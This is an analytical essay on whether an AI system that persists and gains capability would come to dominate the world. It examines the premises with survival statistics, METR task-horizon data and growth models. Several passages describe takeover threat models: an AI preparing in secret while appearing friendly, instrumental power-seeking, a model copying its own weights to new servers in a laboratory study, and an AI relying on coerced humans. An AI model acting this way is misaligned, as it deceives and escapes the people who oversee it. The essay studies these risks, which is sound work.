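# Does persistence with growing capability lead to dominance over time?

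## What does the argument claim, and where does it come from?

Many arguments about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) include the claim that an agent that keeps existing and becoming more capable will eventually control nearly everything, however weak it was at the start. The agent is usually an AI system, though the same reasoning would apply to a family fortune, a state or a species. If the claim is right, a weak system that nobody can get rid of will not stay harmless.

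The best-known source is *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about what might follow if machines came to greatly exceed people in almost every intellectual field. Bostrom argues for particular steps toward control of the world, under conditions that he states. He does not claim that survival and growing capability are enough on their own. That simpler claim leaves out his conditions.

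### Persistence, capability and dominance

Persistence is the continued existence of an agent, or of its goals in copies and successors, over a stated period. Copies and successors matter for software. For example, Anthropic released the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. Something agent-like has persisted if the newer model pursues the older one's goals; otherwise, only the company and its product line have lasted.

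Capability is what an agent can get done with given resources, not the resources or authority it holds. A gifted adviser with no budget or vote is very capable but has little control. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), uses "power" for whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives. That includes capability, but also money, land, allies and legal standing, and an agent can become more capable without gaining any of the others.

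Dominance can mean at least three things, and arguments often shift between them. In the weakest sense, the dominant agent has more resources than any other single party. An agent with 20% of the world's resources might qualify, even though the holders of the other 80% could combine against it. A stronger sense requires nearly all the resources, say 99%. Even that position can be fragile, because an owner who relies on courts and police to protect its property can lose everything if the people who run them decide to stop protecting it.

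Full dominance means controlling enough resources and decisions that no rival or coalition could reverse it. A party could have it with only a modest share of the world's wealth if, for example, it alone commanded a decisive weapon.

An outcome can be permanent without any one agent dominating. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes "lock-in" as an event after which some distribution of power, values or institutions becomes effectively permanent. That distribution could be an equal one, in which case nobody would dominate. People could also lose control permanently without any one agent gaining it. Carlsmith worries that AI systems in aggregate might permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, and he puts less weight than some earlier writers on scenarios in which one actor dominates the world. Evidence for his conclusion is therefore only partial evidence for dominance by a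 single agent.

### Elapsed time, goal horizon and task horizon

"Time horizon" also covers several quantities. The ordinary one is elapsed time, which is how many hours or years pass while an agent exists or works. Another is an agent's goal horizon, which is how far into the future it cares about outcomes. Either can be long without the other. A boulder may sit in a valley for a million years with no goals at all, and a dying person may make careful plans for grandchildren.

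Task horizon is a technical measure, and it produces the numbers most often quoted. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to each model's results. In its simplest form the curve gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* as

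P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *h* is the 50% task horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For o3, a model from OpenAI, *h* came out at around 110 minutes. The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals:

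| Model | 50% task horizon | 80% task horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (Dec 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

From the first model to the last, the 50% figure more than doubled, while the 80% figure rose by less than half. The intervals are wide, so neither change is precise.

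The upward trend in time horizons looks solid. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gave a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, with a possible acceleration after 2024, and METR (2026), using a larger set of tasks, put it at 131 days since 2023. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human timings through the whole calculation, and the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error in those timings as large as the spread between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

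It is less clear how much improvement each doubling represents. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI models than 2-minute tasks. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

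METR's older task set also had an upper limit. From May 2026, METR's running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to an account relayed in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that called for judgment. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

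None of this measures a goal horizon. METR explains that its figure measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes people, not how long an AI agent can act on its own. Agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do, so a "12-hour" task might take a model an hour or two. Repetition doesn't make a task longer, since METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

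A long task horizon shows that a model can string many actions together, which an agent with plans for the next century would need to do. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that agents often struggle with this more than with the single steps. But a model can have this skill without caring about anything after the task ends, just as a contractor can rewire a large building well without caring who lives there in thirty years. The test scores only whether the work passes. Measuring a goal horizon would require a different experiment, such as one where the model could do worse on the present task in exchange for some result after it ends.

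### The argument in six premises

With those terms fixed, the argument needs at least six premises:

1. Survival: the agent, or its goals in copies and successors, continues to exist throughout the period.
2. Growth: its capability keeps rising.
3. Lead: its capability rises faster than that of its rivals, by enough and for long enough to outweigh them together.
4. Conversion: greater capability brings greater control over resources and decisions.
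5. Push: the agent seeks control, or selection among agents favours those that gain it.
6. No effective opposition: nobody stops or reverses the process in time.

The conclusion is that the agent reaches dominance in the full sense.

Survival and growth are not enough for dominance, though people who find the claim obvious tend to have those two in mind. Suppose an agent holds 1% of the world's total capability and doubles its own every ten years. If everyone else also doubles every ten years, its share stays at 1%. If everyone else doubles every five years, then after fifty years the agent has survived and become 32 times as capable, as the premises require, but its share has fallen to about 0.03%.

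Current evidence about AI has the same gap. METR spent eleven weeks examining research inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown at about 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that most of the acceleration by October 2026 was due to AI. This is good evidence of growth relative to Anthropic's own past, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic is ahead of other developers. OpenAI has also been improving. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

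(Those percentages also help in reading METR's charts. A model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks might be expected to do better than 46% on real tasks of two to four hours. The models and the tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but METR itself warns that its older tasks were cleaner than most paid work, with success criteria that a program could check.)

Each point on METR's chart is a separate model, so the rising line shows capability growing across a field or a company's products as new systems replace old ones. It would describe one persisting agent only if goals carried over from model to model, and a longer task horizon is not evidence that they do.

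Even with a lead added, the argument needs further premises. Chess programs have been far better than any person at chess for decades, yet they control nothing outside the game, because nobody gives out territory or budgets for winning at it. The argument therefore has to defend separately the premise that capability converts into control. It also has to defend the premise that a system would seek control, since a system could be able to take over a great deal and have no goal that this would serve. The premise about opposition overlaps with the one about survival, because switching an agent off defeats both, but it is broader, since rivals can also tax, regulate, split up or outbid an agent that survives.

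Carlsmith's report is a useful model for handling a chain of premises like this one. It also has six premises, which run from the feasibility of advanced, planning, strategically aware systems to the permanent disempowerment of humanity by 2070 and the judgement that this would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability assuming the earlier ones hold. His overall estimate was about 5% in 2021, and he later raised it to more than 10%. Conditional probabilities matter for the persistence argument too, because its premises are not independent. An agent with a very large lead is harder to stop and probably more likely to survive. Multiplying six separate guesses, which gives 26% if each is 80%, will therefore tend to produce too low an estimate.

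### What Bostrom's threshold assumes

Bostrom comes closest to the bare claim in his passage on the "wise-singleton sustainability threshold", which relies on his idea of a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and could control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory.

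The concept of a singleton is broader than dictatorship or even world government. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that becomes self-enforcing once enough people follow it. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach. Whether something is a singleton therefore depends on the region and on who could interfere there, and the same is true of dominance.

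According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the sixth chapter of Bostrom's book, a set of capabilities exceeds the threshold if and only if a wise singleton with those capabilities could take over much of the accessible universe. "Wise" means patient and alert to existential risks, and "singleton" here means an agent that acts as one and has no opponents. Bostrom thinks the threshold is low enough that human intelligence already exceeds it, as would some sets of skills that are strong in only a few narrow areas. The singleton would gain the matter and energy that space colonisation might make available, which he estimates could support at least 10^85 computational operations, or 10^58 emulated human lives.

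The condition assumes away most of the difficulty, which is why time and modest capability seem sufficient for nearly everything. The agent has no opponents, so there is no one it must outgrow and no one to stop it, and the premises about lead and opposition hold automatically. Internal unity rules out civil war and factions. Alertness to existential risk deals with many of the ways the agent might fail to survive, and patience lets it accept slow progress. The agent still has to solve problems of engineering and logistics, but it has a very long time to do so.

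On Bostrom's account, humanity's capabilities exceed the threshold, but they don't guarantee that we will colonize the universe, because we are not a wise singleton. An AI system with similar abilities would be in the same position in a world full of people, companies and other AI systems. The threshold concerns what an agent could do after overcoming its rivals on Earth, so it can't be used to show that the agent would overcome them.

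Bostrom sets a much higher standard when he discusses how an AI might take control from people. The chapter lists "superpowers" such as strategising, hacking, social manipulation and technology research, and he counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. That is an enormous relative advantage, whereas the wise-singleton threshold is a low, absolute level of capability. I think much of the persistence argument's appeal comes from combining the low threshold with a conclusion that only the higher standard would support.

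Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a stage between an ordinary lead and a singleton, in which an agency's lead in technology and other assets is large enough to permit complete world domination. According to *Superintelligence*, an agency with this advantage could form a singleton, which does not establish that it would. *What is a Singleton?* describes how this might happen. The leading agency uses its technological superiority to prevent others from catching up, especially in the technologies that matter for its security. If it left the advantage unused, its rivals might draw level, so forming a singleton still depends on the agency seeking control.

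Bostrom also says a singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance and other security technologies develop so that no internal challenger can arise. Before a singleton forms, he notes, several things limit bad rulers. A state that stagnates can fall behind its competitors, other states may invade or intervene, people can emigrate, and more successful societies offer an example to reformers. These limits are reasons to expect that power, however large, may be reversible. They would not operate under a bad singleton, which is why he counts its formation as a major risk.

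In 2005, Bostrom thought that Earth-originating intelligent life would more likely than not form a singleton eventually. He cited as historical evidence the growth of social organisation from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. If that trend does point to a singleton, one likely form is an arrangement that many parties build together, and that would not support the idea that a single persistent agent outgrows the rest.

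### Deliberate choice, unequal growth and selection

The premise about a push does not specify how dominance would come about. There are three main routes, and persistence matters much more in some than in others.

An agent may seek control deliberately because it works out that control would help it get what it wants. Carlsmith hypothesizes that suitably strategic agents have reason by default to gain and keep power, because power serves most objectives. This is a version of the thesis known as instrumental convergence. He contrasts such agents with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread or to defeat the people cleaning it up. Bostrom's takeover scenario also involves deliberate choice. Researchers build a system that helps to improve itself, and it becomes the main force in its own improvement, prepares in secret while appearing friendly, and finally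 acts openly. Time matters little in this scenario, because if the improvement is quick enough, the agent needs to survive for only a few years. Time matters much more in the version associated with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which a patient AI can wait without hurting its chances.

Unequal growth requires no such plan. If one party's resources compound faster than everyone else's, its share rises whether or not it cares about its share. This is the route on which a small advantage, held for a long time, could explain most of the outcome, but the immediate outcome is only a large share. One still has to explain why the others could not take it back, and why the difference in growth lasts when rivals can often copy whatever is working. A strong form of this second objection is the strategy-stealing assumption, that those who hold most of the resources can match a challenger's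 methods and so keep their share. AI that speeds up AI research might create a lasting difference, though at least two rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic, report using it.

In a population of varied agents, selection makes those that survive and expand best more common, even if none of them has any interest in power. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* describes Bostrom's concern that highly optimised agents could replace present-day minds in a Darwinian race for the reachable universe. It also describes his suggestion that only a singleton able to control evolution could prevent this. The winner of such a race is a type of agent, and its members may fight one another throughout, with none of them dominant.

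A singleton would end the race inside its own domain, since it could decide which agents multiply. The race might continue outside that domain. The same essay mentions Caspar Oesterheld's suggestion that a singleton AI on Earth could still face competition from extraterrestrials. Selection also tends to be slower than a planned takeover, because it needs many rounds of copying and loss before a type becomes common. A lineage that depends on selection has to survive all of those rounds and keep the traits that gave it the advantage.

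## How likely is anything to last for a very long time?

The argument's first premise is that the agent survives, which is a stronger assumption than it may seem. An agent that needs centuries to outgrow its rivals has to survive every one of those years, and small yearly risks add up. How fast they add up depends on the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that something which has survived so far comes to an end, whether through destruction, replacement or change beyond recognition.

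### Adding up the hazard

Write *h(s)* for the hazard at time *s*. In a short interval *ds*, a fraction 1 − *h(s)ds* of the survivors gets through. Multiplying all those fractions together gives the chance of surviving to time *t*:

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds)

If the hazard is a constant 1% a year, its integral over 100 years is 1, so the chance of survival is exp(−1), or about 37%. Over 1,000 years, the integral is 10 and the chance is about 0.005%.

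If the hazard starts at 1% a year and halves every 50 years, its total over all future time is 0.01 × 50 / ln 2, or about 0.72. The chance of surviving forever is then exp(−0.72), or about 49%. Nearly all the danger comes in the first few centuries.

A falling hazard does not always have this effect. A hazard of 1/(100 + *t*) a year also starts at 1% and shrinks towards zero, but its total over time grows without limit, so the chance of survival falls towards zero. The table also includes a case in which the hazard halves every 50 years, apart from a constant risk of 0.01% a year.

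| Yearly hazard | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% | 37% | 0.005% | almost 0 | 0 |
| 1%, halving every 50 years | 58% | 49% | 49% | 49% |
| 1/(100 + *t*) | 50% | 9% | 1% | 0 |
| 1%, halving every 50 years, plus a constant 0.01% | 58% | 44% | 18% | 0 |

Indefinite survival therefore requires a hazard that falls fast enough for the total to stay finite, and growing capability helps only if it lowers the hazard. Suppose an agent's hazard is inversely proportional to its capability. If its capability doubles every 50 years, it has the 49% chance of surviving indefinitely shown in the second row. If its capability instead grows linearly, adding its original level every century, it is in the third row and will almost surely fail eventually. If an agent's capability doesn't affect its hazard, it stays in the first row however capable it becomes.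 Capability can also raise the hazard. For example, regulators may break up a large company that they would have ignored when it was small.

### Empires and firms

Political power can become steadily more concentrated without any one holder lasting. Taagepera, in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, calculated that the effective number of separate polities, measured by area, fell from close to a million to 24 over 5,000 years. If that trend continued, there would be a single world polity around the year 4000. But few of the states that absorbed others have lasted a thousand years, as Taagepera points out elsewhere, and the Mongol and British empires held their vast areas only briefly.

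*The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) found that the lifetimes of 41 ancient empires, dating from between 3000 BCE and 600 CE, follow an exponential distribution. A constant hazard produces this distribution, meaning that an empire that has lasted three centuries is as likely to end in the next year as a new one. The empires' typical time-scale of about 220 years corresponds to a hazard of roughly 0.45% a year. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) repeated the analysis with 168 empires from the last five millennia, whose mean lifetime was 298 years and median 210, and found that an exponential curve again fitted well.

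The model predicts that about six of the 168 empires would last more than a thousand years, and five did. It fits the very oldest less well. It predicts only 0.2 empires lasting 2,000 years, but the Pandyan dynasty in south India and Elam in Iran each lasted about that long. Two cases can't establish much, especially since the dates depend on judgement calls. For example, Ciliberti's database treats Rome and Byzantium as one empire but each Chinese dynasty as a separate one.

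*The vulnerability of aging states*, by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, reports that a state's risk of termination rises over its first 200 years and then levels off. The sample was 324 premodern states, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). Resilience, a website that covered the study, reports that a second database of 291 polities gave similar results. These results conflict with Arbesman's for young states, but neither analysis finds that old states are safer than young ones.

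Size did not obviously protect empires either. Ciliberti roughly measured an empire's size by the number of modern countries it covered, and found that empires typically collapsed while still close to their historical average. Those that lasted less than three centuries tended to stay at their maximum size until the end. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* suggests one reason. In its simulation of Old World states, large states had fewer rivals able to invade them, but all the largest empires still fell to internal crises, which the model ties to population growth and a shortage of elite positions. These collapses follow partly from the model's assumption that every agrarian state faces the same internal pressures.

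Firms die much faster. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied 26,561 publicly traded companies in North America between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in their database and as dead when it stopped. Some firms were still trading when the records ended, so their full lifespans were unknown. The half-life was seven years without those firms and ten to twelve years with them. A half-life of ten years means a hazard of about 7% a year. The hazard barely changed with age, except that it was lower in the first few years, perhaps because newly listed firms were still spending the money they had just raised. Companies that were larger at birth lasted longer.

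Mergers and acquisitions caused 45% of these deaths, and bankruptcy and liquidation together caused only 8%. The staff and machinery of an acquired firm often carry on under new owners. For the persistence argument, this still counts as an ending unless the old firm's goals survive too, because the buyer now decides how to use the capability.

As with empires, a constant hazard fits most firms but not the oldest. Several companies have lasted for hundreds of years, including Kongo Gumi, a Japanese company founded in 578 that went into liquidation in 2006. Yet Daepp and colleagues calculated that at a hazard of 10% a year, about 4,500 of 100 million companies would reach their hundredth year and none would reach their two-hundredth. Some firms must therefore face a far lower hazard than the average, though we can't identify them in advance from the average. Among a thousand firms with a half-life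 of ten years, about one should last a century, so it is likely that some firm will last that long, but this gives little reason to expect that any particular firm will.

### Species, and whether age brings safety

In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed a law of constant extinction, under which a taxon (a species, genus or other group) has the same chance of dying out whatever its age, if ecological conditions stay comparable. His explanation, the Red Queen hypothesis, concerns a species' capability relative to others. As *Running with the Red Queen* describes it, other species respond to each adaptation with their own, so every species has to keep evolving just to keep up. A lineage might therefore improve for millions of years without becoming any less likely to go extinct.

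Later tests give the law partial support. Žliobaitė (2024), in *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion*, plotted the survival of fossil mammal species against their age and found the pattern of a constant hazard in each of the six largest orders. In hominins, our own branch of the primates, the risk of extinction instead seemed to rise with age. But the hominin data are few, and researchers may have divided the fossils into too many species.

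The law also seems to fail in a crisis. *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* found that age had no effect on extinction risk in quiet periods but a strong effect during the mass extinction at the end of the Permian, when older lineages were more likely to disappear, perhaps because they were adapted to conditions that were disappearing. *Dinosaur biodiversity declined well before the asteroid impact* similarly reports that age made no difference across the Late Cretaceous as a whole, but that older species were at greater risk during the final ten million years of decline.

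A wide range may help a species survive more than a long history does. Studies that Žliobaitė cites find lower extinction risk among species with larger ranges, but in her own data, how widely a species spread was only very mildly correlated with how long it lasted.

This is hard to reconcile with the Lindy effect, the popular claim that the longer things that don't wear out, such as books and ideas, have lasted, the longer they can be expected to last. In a simple version, something that has lasted *t* years has an even chance of lasting *t* more. The third row of the table shows this case for something already a century old. Even if the Lindy claim were true of AI systems, a hundred-year-old system would have only a 9% chance of lasting another thousand years and zero chance of lasting forever.

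Some groups do look Lindy-like. Older genera of marine animals have been more likely than younger ones to survive extinction events, although Johnson (2025), in *Curve-fitting alone cannot validate neutral theory*, doubts that higher risk among the young is a general pattern. Even where the pattern is real, it doesn't necessarily mean that lasting makes anything safer. In a population where half the members face a hazard of 10% a year and the other half 0.1%, the average hazard starts at about 5%. After 50 years almost all the high-risk members have gone, and the average among the survivors is 0.17%, although no member's own risk has changed.

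Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026), in *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*, tested whether this sorting could account for the marine record. In their model, each genus has a fixed toughness, and its luck varies from one extinction event to the next. The model's survival rates for genera of different ages closely matched the real ones (correlation 0.95), and letting toughness grow with age barely improved the fit. The paper is a preprint and describes only the overall pattern, so some lineages may still have become hardier. But on this account, an AI system's twenty-year record would be evidence that it had been robust all along, and lasting another twenty years would not make it more robust.

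### Why an AI system might last longer

None of these cases had backups. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can, would remove several of the usual causes of institutional change. These include foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, and technological or social changes that favour new values. The argument has three parts: preserving information, carrying out intentions over time, and preventing disruption.

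Information is the easiest part to preserve. An AI system's learned behaviour is encoded in numbers called weights, which people can copy exactly. Suppose people keep five copies in different places and replace any lost ones every year. If each copy has a 1% chance of being lost in a given year, and the losses are independent, the chance of losing all five in the same year is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. Over a million years, that adds up to about 0.01%. Comparing copies also exposes damage, because a fault in one will not match the other four.

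No empire or firm ever had protection like that, but it depends heavily on the copies failing independently. If there is also a 0.1% chance each year that one event destroys all five copies, the chance of lasting a thousand years falls to 37%. Such an event could be a court order or a developer's decision to replace the model everywhere.

Preserved weights also don't guarantee preserved goals, since a system that keeps learning may change. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill proposes a remedy in which a ruling power builds an AGI to enforce a constitution and keeps copies of its original weights. The ruling power can then reload the original to check whether later systems still follow the constitution as originally intended. The check works only if the original can understand a world very different from the one it was trained in, and if somebody acts when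 it finds a fault. Still, a dynasty or a company has no comparable way to consult its founders after they die.

Preventing disruption is the hardest part, and it requires much more than copying. MacAskill expects advanced AI to predict and manage most environmental shocks. He also thinks upheaval from new technology would end once a civilisation had discovered nearly everything, and that concentrated power would remove outside competitors. That could make the hazard very low, but mostly for an agent that already dominates. His main example starts by assuming a global hegemon and uses its dominance to explain its persistence, so it doesn't show that persistence leads to dominance.

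He describes ways to last that don't require control of the world. For example, one country could entrench a regime within its own borders, or defence could become so much easier than attack that every power kept what it had. Either would let an agent last without making it dominant, and strong defences would also protect its rivals.

Another idea in the essay, "lock-in escape velocity", comes closer to showing how a temporary position could become permanent. A government that is secure for 10 years uses that time to secure the next 20, then uses those to secure the next 40, and so on. If each stage has a 90% chance of success, the government has a 35% chance of getting through ten stages, which cover about 10,000 years, and a 4% chance of getting through thirty, which cover more than ten billion. At 99% per stage, the chance of getting through thirty stages is 74%, and ten billion years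 is close enough to permanence for almost any purpose. With any constant risk of failure per stage, the chance of survival still tends to zero as the stages continue. But if the risk starts at 10% and halves at each stage, the chance of surviving forever is about 81%.

So the lock-in argument describes a hazard that could fall fast enough, but it does not show that the hazard will. No institution has yet got through many such stages, and the success rates are assumptions. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, an earlier advocate of the argument calls their own main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* has since set out the mechanisms in much more detail, but that detail does not supply a track record of survival.

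### Power, chips and human upkeep

A file of weights can do nothing until somebody runs it. Running it requires chips and electricity, and at present people are needed to make the chips, generate the electricity and repair whatever breaks.

In the 2026 interview *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI might become self-sufficient, meaning that if every person died, AI systems could keep the mines, factories and power plants going and still increase their own numbers. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee, a journalist, puts the chance within 20 years at under 10%. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

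Much of their disagreement is about physical work. Lee argues that robots still lack the dexterity of human hands, and that a machine that breaks down every week is uneconomic however good its software is. He gives the example of sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed to work well six years ago but still aren't everywhere. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of many jobs and keep paying people to do the rest. Cotra thinks the larger obstacle is the robots' control software, which is improving, and that highly intelligent systems might find a different way to do physical work, such as using tiny self-replicating machines.

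Lee and Cotra also disagree about tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers never write down. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that chip shortages make it profitable to automate this knowledge, and that AI systems might learn it quickly by trial and error.

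Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agrees. Nobody has mapped the supply chain well enough to check. The number of people needed may matter more than the date when AI becomes fully self-sufficient. Cotra argues that once a few thousand people would be enough, an AI system might get by with people it had coerced or who had willingly sided with it. Clark, in *Import AI 462*, treats progress towards self-sufficiency as a measure of how much bargaining power people are losing.

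Replicating is easier than building an independent industrial base, but AI models still could not replicate reliably in early 2026. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they could not reliably complete key steps, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. Agents also could not sustain the autonomous operation that a loss of human control would require. In at least one laboratory study, though, a model given the opportunity copied to new servers what researchers had told it were its own code and weights. The length of tasks that AI models can complete has been growing quickly, so these findings from February 2026 may not hold for later models.

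A system that could copy itself would still depend on the human economy, but it would no longer need anyone's permission to run. Unauthorised copies could run on computers that people maintain for other reasons, much as mice live on grain that people grow to feed themselves. Spreading would protect the system from local accidents, but not from a collapse in chip production or a thorough search by the people who run the machines.

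Dependence can also help an AI system survive, because people look after things that are useful to them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models an AI lineage that can either provide a service to people, who then restore it after a shock, or develop the ability to restore itself. When self-restoration takes no resources, the best strategy in the model includes less service as that ability grows relative to human help, and eventually none. Growth in the number of AI systems has a similar effect, because a fixed human capacity for repair is spread over more of them. This result is theoretical, but it suggests that one thing keeping an AI system's hazard low today may weaken as its capability grows.

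For now, an AI system would have to survive a period in which people could withdraw their support. If its hazard then were like a listed firm's, it would have about a 50% chance of surviving Cotra's 10 years and a 3% chance of surviving Lee's 50. At a hazard of 1% a year, the chances would be 90% and 61%.

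## When does growth turn a small lead into nearly everything?

How quickly a surviving agent could approach dominance through growth depends on how much faster it grows than its rivals and how long that difference lasts.

### Shares under steady growth

Suppose one party's resources, *x*, grow at a rate *g* a year and everyone else's, *y*, grow at a rate *h*. With continuous compounding,

x(t) = x₀e^(gt) and y(t) = y₀e^(ht)

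The party's share is s = x/(x + y), so its odds, s/(1 − s), are simply x/y. Taking logarithms gives

ln(s/(1 − s)) = ln(x₀/y₀) + (g − h)t

The log-odds of the party's share therefore rise linearly, at a rate equal to the difference between the two growth rates. A party growing at 3% against 1% gains share exactly as fast as one growing at 30% against 28%.

A share of 1% has log-odds of about −4.6, a half share has 0, and 99% has 4.6. For a party that starts with 1%, the times are:

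| Growth advantage | Time to reach 50% | Time to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | Never |
| 2 percentage points a year | 230 years | 460 years |
| 10 percentage points a year | 46 years | 92 years |

Starting size matters less than one might expect. With a growth advantage of 2 percentage points a year, a party that starts with 0.01% of all resources reaches half of the total only 230 years later than one that starts with 1%. A party that starts with a billionth would get there in a little over 1,000 years. This is the strongest argument that a persistent agent wins however weak it is at first.

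But an advantage this small has to last. If the 2-point advantage disappears after a century, the party's share stops at about 7%. If it halves every 50 years, the share never passes about 4%, because the advantage summed over all future time is finite, as is the sum of the falling hazards in the previous section. A 10-point advantage that halves every 50 years would still take the party to 93%. The arithmetic is the same whether the advantage comes from earning better returns or from saving more of them.

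When a party has many rivals, its share rises only while it grows faster than the average. *The law of proportionate growth and its siblings* (Schweitzer, 2019) gives the equation, in which a party's share grows at the party's own rate minus the size-weighted average rate. This average rises as slow growers' shares shrink, so a party can gain share for a long time and still lose it in the end. Suppose three parties start with 90%, 9.9% and 0.1% of the total and grow at 2%, 4% and 6% a year. The middle party's share climbs to 62% after 170 years, then falls towards zero as the smallest party overtakes it. An agent that relies on steady growth therefore has to outgrow every newcomer as well as its original rivals.

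### When growth depends on size

Exponential growth is one case of a more general law,

dx/dt = kx^p

where *k* measures how efficiently something grows and *p* measures how its growth responds to its size. Dividing by *x* gives a percentage growth rate of kx^(p−1). If *p* is below 1, this rate falls as the thing gets larger. If *p* is 1, the rate is constant, and if *p* is above 1 the rate rises with size, which is superexponential growth.

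Kamimura and Kaneko (2017) describe how competing molecules fare in each case in *Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network*. Below 1, all the competitors survive, and equally efficient ones end up with equal shares. At 1, the fastest grower wins. Above 1, an early leader can win even against a more efficient rival.

When *p* is 2, the solution is

x(t) = x₀/(1 − x₀kt)

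Two equally efficient parties, with *k* = 1, start at 1.1 and 1.0. They reach 2.4 and 2.0 at *t* = 0.5, and 110 and 10 at *t* = 0.9. The leader's share rises from 52% to 92%, whereas under exponential growth it would have stayed at 52%.

Under the formula, the leader becomes infinitely large at about *t* = 0.91, when its rival has reached only 11. Nothing real can grow infinitely large, so the formula must stop applying before then, and how far apart the two get depends on when it stops.

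von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry (2012), in *The monetary growth order*, describe what happens when the competitors differ in efficiency and the total stays fixed, as in a reactor with a steady inflow of food and outflow of product. (Shares follow the same course if the total can grow freely, though at a different speed.) The last column applies their results to a party that is twice as efficient as its only rival but starts with 10% of the total.

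| *p* | What decides the outcome | Final share of the efficient latecomer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ratio of efficiencies | 67% |
| 1/2 | Square of that ratio | 80% |
| 1 | The more efficient party takes everything | 100% |
| 2 | The party with the larger product of efficiency and starting size takes everything | 0% |

When *p* = 2, the latecomer would have to start with more than a third of the total to win. So superexponential growth concentrates resources, but it works against an agent that starts small and relies on patience. Such an agent does best at exactly *p* = 1, or if it can begin growing superexponentially before its rivals do.

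Small departures from exponential growth add up over long periods. Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry apply the same law to money. Ordinary compounding at 5% multiplies any sum by 148 in a century. If *p* is 0.99, €1 grows 132-fold but €1 billion grows only 54-fold. If *p* is 1.01, the billion would grow about 570-fold. Growth that looks exponential for a few decades could therefore be slightly slower or slightly faster than exponential, and the long-run winner depends on which it is.

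The growth law can also change as something grows. Kamimura and Kaneko simulated two kinds of molecule that help to copy each other. When copying was slow, their numbers rose superexponentially. When it was fast, the molecules crowded together and only those at the edge had room to multiply, so the total rose roughly as *t*² on a flat surface and *t*³ in three dimensions. Anyone spreading outwards through space at a steady speed would also grow roughly as *t*³, which makes *p* only 2/3. A latecomer spreading at the same speed would therefore narrow the relative gap as long as unclaimed space remained.

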